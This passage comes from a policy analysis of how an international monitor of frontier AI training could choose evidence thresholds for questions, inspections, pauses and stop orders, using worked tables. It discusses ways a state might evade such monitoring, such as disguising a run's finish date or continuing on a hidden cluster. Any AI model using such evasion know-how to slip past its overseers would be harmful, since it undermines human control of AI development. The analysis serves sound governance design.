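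In an AI dispute, the accused government would have similar reasons to stress every innocent explanation. Daley suggests settling as much as possible beforehand, through tests with agreed threat models, disclosed funding, independent replication and stated ranges of uncertainty. The scientists who developed verification for the later test-ban treaty worked for two decades, and an AI agreement would need results much sooner. Governments could still argue about whether the evidence met a fixed standard, but with a falling standard they could also argue about when the run would finish.

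Voting rules may matter more than the written standard. The council in the draft by Scher and colleagues needs consensus, so in practice the evidence must satisfy the member hardest to persuade, which may well be the accused. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that an international judge could approve search warrants, with the host country consenting to the judge's appointment. The country would then consent before a dispute arose and couldn't withhold consent once it was under suspicion.

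A violator that knows the schedule could do its most visible work early, while the standard is high, or make a run look slower than it is. In the eight-week example it would gain little from the first tactic, because the number of net positive signs the monitor needs varies only between two and four. Stretching out the run would also give the monitor more weeks of evidence. Disguising the finish date is a bigger danger. The agreement could make its thresholds public but keep its estimates of finish dates confidential, although an accused party then couldn't challenge those estimates. Daley proposes a panel that both sides trust for sensitive tests of the monitoring system, and such a panel could also check the estimates.

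### A ladder of responses

Most of these objections concern severe responses, but a monitor usually has milder ones too. Each response has its own loss from a false alarm, A, and so its own terminal threshold. The table uses made-up values of A, given as a share of L, the loss from a missed violation. It assumes for now that each response would prevent all the harm from a real run.

| Response | Cost if the suspicion is false | Terminal threshold |
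|---|---|---|
| Written question | L/200 | 0.5% |
| Inspection | L/20 | 4.8% |
| Two-week pause with an inspection | L/10 | 9.1% |
| Permanent order to stop the run | L/4 | 20% |
| Military strike | 3L | 75% |

A suspicion of 5% is therefore enough for an inspection, even though 19 of 20 sites inspected at that level would be innocent. Scher similarly says that lie detector results could prompt further investigation even if they are weak or unreliable.

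In practice, milder steps prevent less. If a written question uncovers a real run only 5% of the time, the loss it can be expected to prevent is 5% of L, and its threshold is 9.1%, which is higher than the threshold for an inspection. A step belongs low on the ladder only if it prevents enough loss to justify the burden it imposes.

A 5% threshold still limits where inspectors can go. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centers worldwide are large enough to hold 1,000 H100 chips. Suppose there are 1,325 and exactly one hides a prohibited run. With no other reason to suspect a particular site, the monitor starts with a probability below 0.1% that the run is there, and needs five net positive signs to justify an inspection. Over a long watch, about 19 innocent sites would reach that score by chance, so inspectors would visit about 20 sites to find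 one run. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow that many inspections in a single country each year.

The possibility of an inspection also changes the standard for stopping the machines. Let A₁ be the cost of inspecting an innocent site, and let e be the share of the harm that the monitor would still prevent if it inspected first and stopped the run only after finding it. Assume that the inspection never incriminates an innocent operator, and that an immediate order to stop would prevent all the harm. An inspection is better than doing nothing when the odds are above

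A₁/(eL),

and an immediate order to stop is better than an inspection when the odds are above

(A − A₁)/((1 − e)L).

With A₁ at 20 units, A at 100 and L at 400, the thresholds are as follows.

| Harm still prevented by inspecting first | Inspect at or above | Stop the run at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3% | 66.7% |
| 60% | 7.7% | 33.3% |
| 40% | 11.1% | 25% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |

When there is plenty of time, the monitor should stop the machines without an inspection only if it is at least two-thirds sure. As the run nears completion, inspecting first prevents less harm, so the threshold for stopping the run falls and the threshold for inspecting rises. The two thresholds move toward each other, like those for acting and closing in the earlier examples, because an inspection is a costly way to get more evidence.

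The ladder therefore works best if the monitor starts using it early. In the earlier example of a 98-day run, the monitor had to decide by day 57 whether to order a stop. Under the draft, the explanation and the opening of the site could take six days, so the monitor would have to raise its concern by about day 50. It would have to do so even earlier if the council was slow to decide on an inspection, since the draft sets no time limit for that decision.

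An inspection may also harm an innocent country by more than L/20. Daley notes that one data center may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence work and military programs. Inspectors could learn how quickly a country can bring computing power into use and where its bottlenecks are. If that raises the harm from an inspection from 20 units to 80, the inspection threshold in the first row rises to 18.2% and the threshold for stopping the run falls to 33.3%, so the ladder has almost no steps left with low thresholds. Daley wants monitoring designed to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, and to let the inspected party check what the inspectors collected and kept. Such monitoring would reduce the harm again, but Daley says it is conjecture whether it can work against a hostile state.

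Governments may also avoid inspections because asking for one is an accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice challenge inspections that the inspected country can't refuse, but Scher reports that no member has ever done so. An agreement could choose some sites at random so that a visit wouldn't imply suspicion. The limit of 20 inspections a year is another reason to hold back, because using one in March leaves one fewer for October. If unused inspections expire, that reason weakens toward the end of the year, and the monitor should become more willing to use the ones it has left.

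### Pauses that buy time

A pause removes the deadline for as long as it lasts. If the monitor can verify that a run has stopped, the run's hazard rate is zero, and a late inspection can be as useful as an early one.

Suppose the monitor has one last chance to act, and the posterior probability of a real run is 30%. Closing the case has an expected loss of 120 units, and stopping the run permanently has an expected loss of 70. A two-week pause with an inspection imposes a loss of 40 units on an innocent operator, half from the lost time and half from the intrusion. If the inspection detects a real run 90% of the time, the pause has an expected loss of 40 units, and it is the best of the three options at any posterior between 10% and 60%. If a pause were not available, the monitor would order a permanent stop once the posterior reached 20%.

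This suggests that an agreement could act on weak evidence without lowering its standard for severe measures as far. Near the end of a run, a modest suspicion would justify a short pause, while a permanent stop would still require a posterior of about 60%. Both thresholds depend on the assumed losses. At a posterior of 30%, adding the pause to an inspection is worthwhile if, because of delay, inspecting first would prevent less than about 78% of the harm.

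A pause without access to the site may only postpone the same decision, because monitoring the site's electricity use reveals little while the machines are off. To make that decision, inspectors need to see records and saved copies of the model, and to talk to the people who worked on it.

#### What does a pause cost an innocent operator?

The cost of idle chips gives a rough lower bound on the loss. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so the 20,000 chips in the earlier example would cost $625 million. If they lose their value evenly over five years, two weeks of idleness wastes about $5 million. Staff, buildings and delayed products would add to that, but the total may still be small compared with the harm from a dangerous model.

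Losing ground to rivals could matter more. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A two-week pause on one side would use up about a fifteenth of that lead, and a series of pauses could erase it. OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily delayed frontier training for weeks in 2026, which suggests that developers can survive a pause. But a rival could use a forced pause to harm a competitor.

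Making the accuser pay for a pause that turns out to be unjustified would discourage exaggeration. The payment wouldn't reduce the total loss, since the machines would still have stood idle. If it were too high, a monitor with an honest suspicion might hesitate until it was too late.

#### Can the monitor check that the run has stopped?

Koopmanschap and Barten think a complete shutdown is reliable if all the chips are in a controlled facility, because someone can cut the power from a single point and inspectors can confirm that the hardware stays off. Methods that would stop only the suspicious work are unfinished, so for now a reliable pause may have to shut down everything at a site, including services for customers unconnected to the dispute. That makes a pause more expensive for an innocent operator and raises the threshold for ordering one.

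Pausing a site doesn't necessarily pause the run. The operator may have copied a checkpoint to another cluster and continued there. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out well-hidden facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A hidden cluster smaller than the paused one would slow the run. On day 40 of the 98-day run, the remaining work would take 58 days on the original 20,000 chips but 116 days on 10,000. The pause would then delay completion by about two months, although it wouldn't reduce the hazard to zero. If the hidden cluster is as large as the paused one, the pause may cause almost no delay.

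A pause also has to take effect before the run ends. If governments need three weeks to agree on one, it is no faster than the permanent stop it was meant to replace. Scher and colleagues would let the agreement's technical body pause a declared run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. For an undeclared run, the draft requires a government that discovers it to report and halt it. That requirement helps little if the same government is responsible for the run.

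A pause should end on a fixed date unless the monitor has new evidence. Otherwise, an accuser could keep renewing the pause indefinitely on a weak suspicion. In the example, an inspection that finds nothing lowers the posterior from 30% to 4.1%, well below the 10% needed to justify the pause, so the operator should be free to restart the machines.
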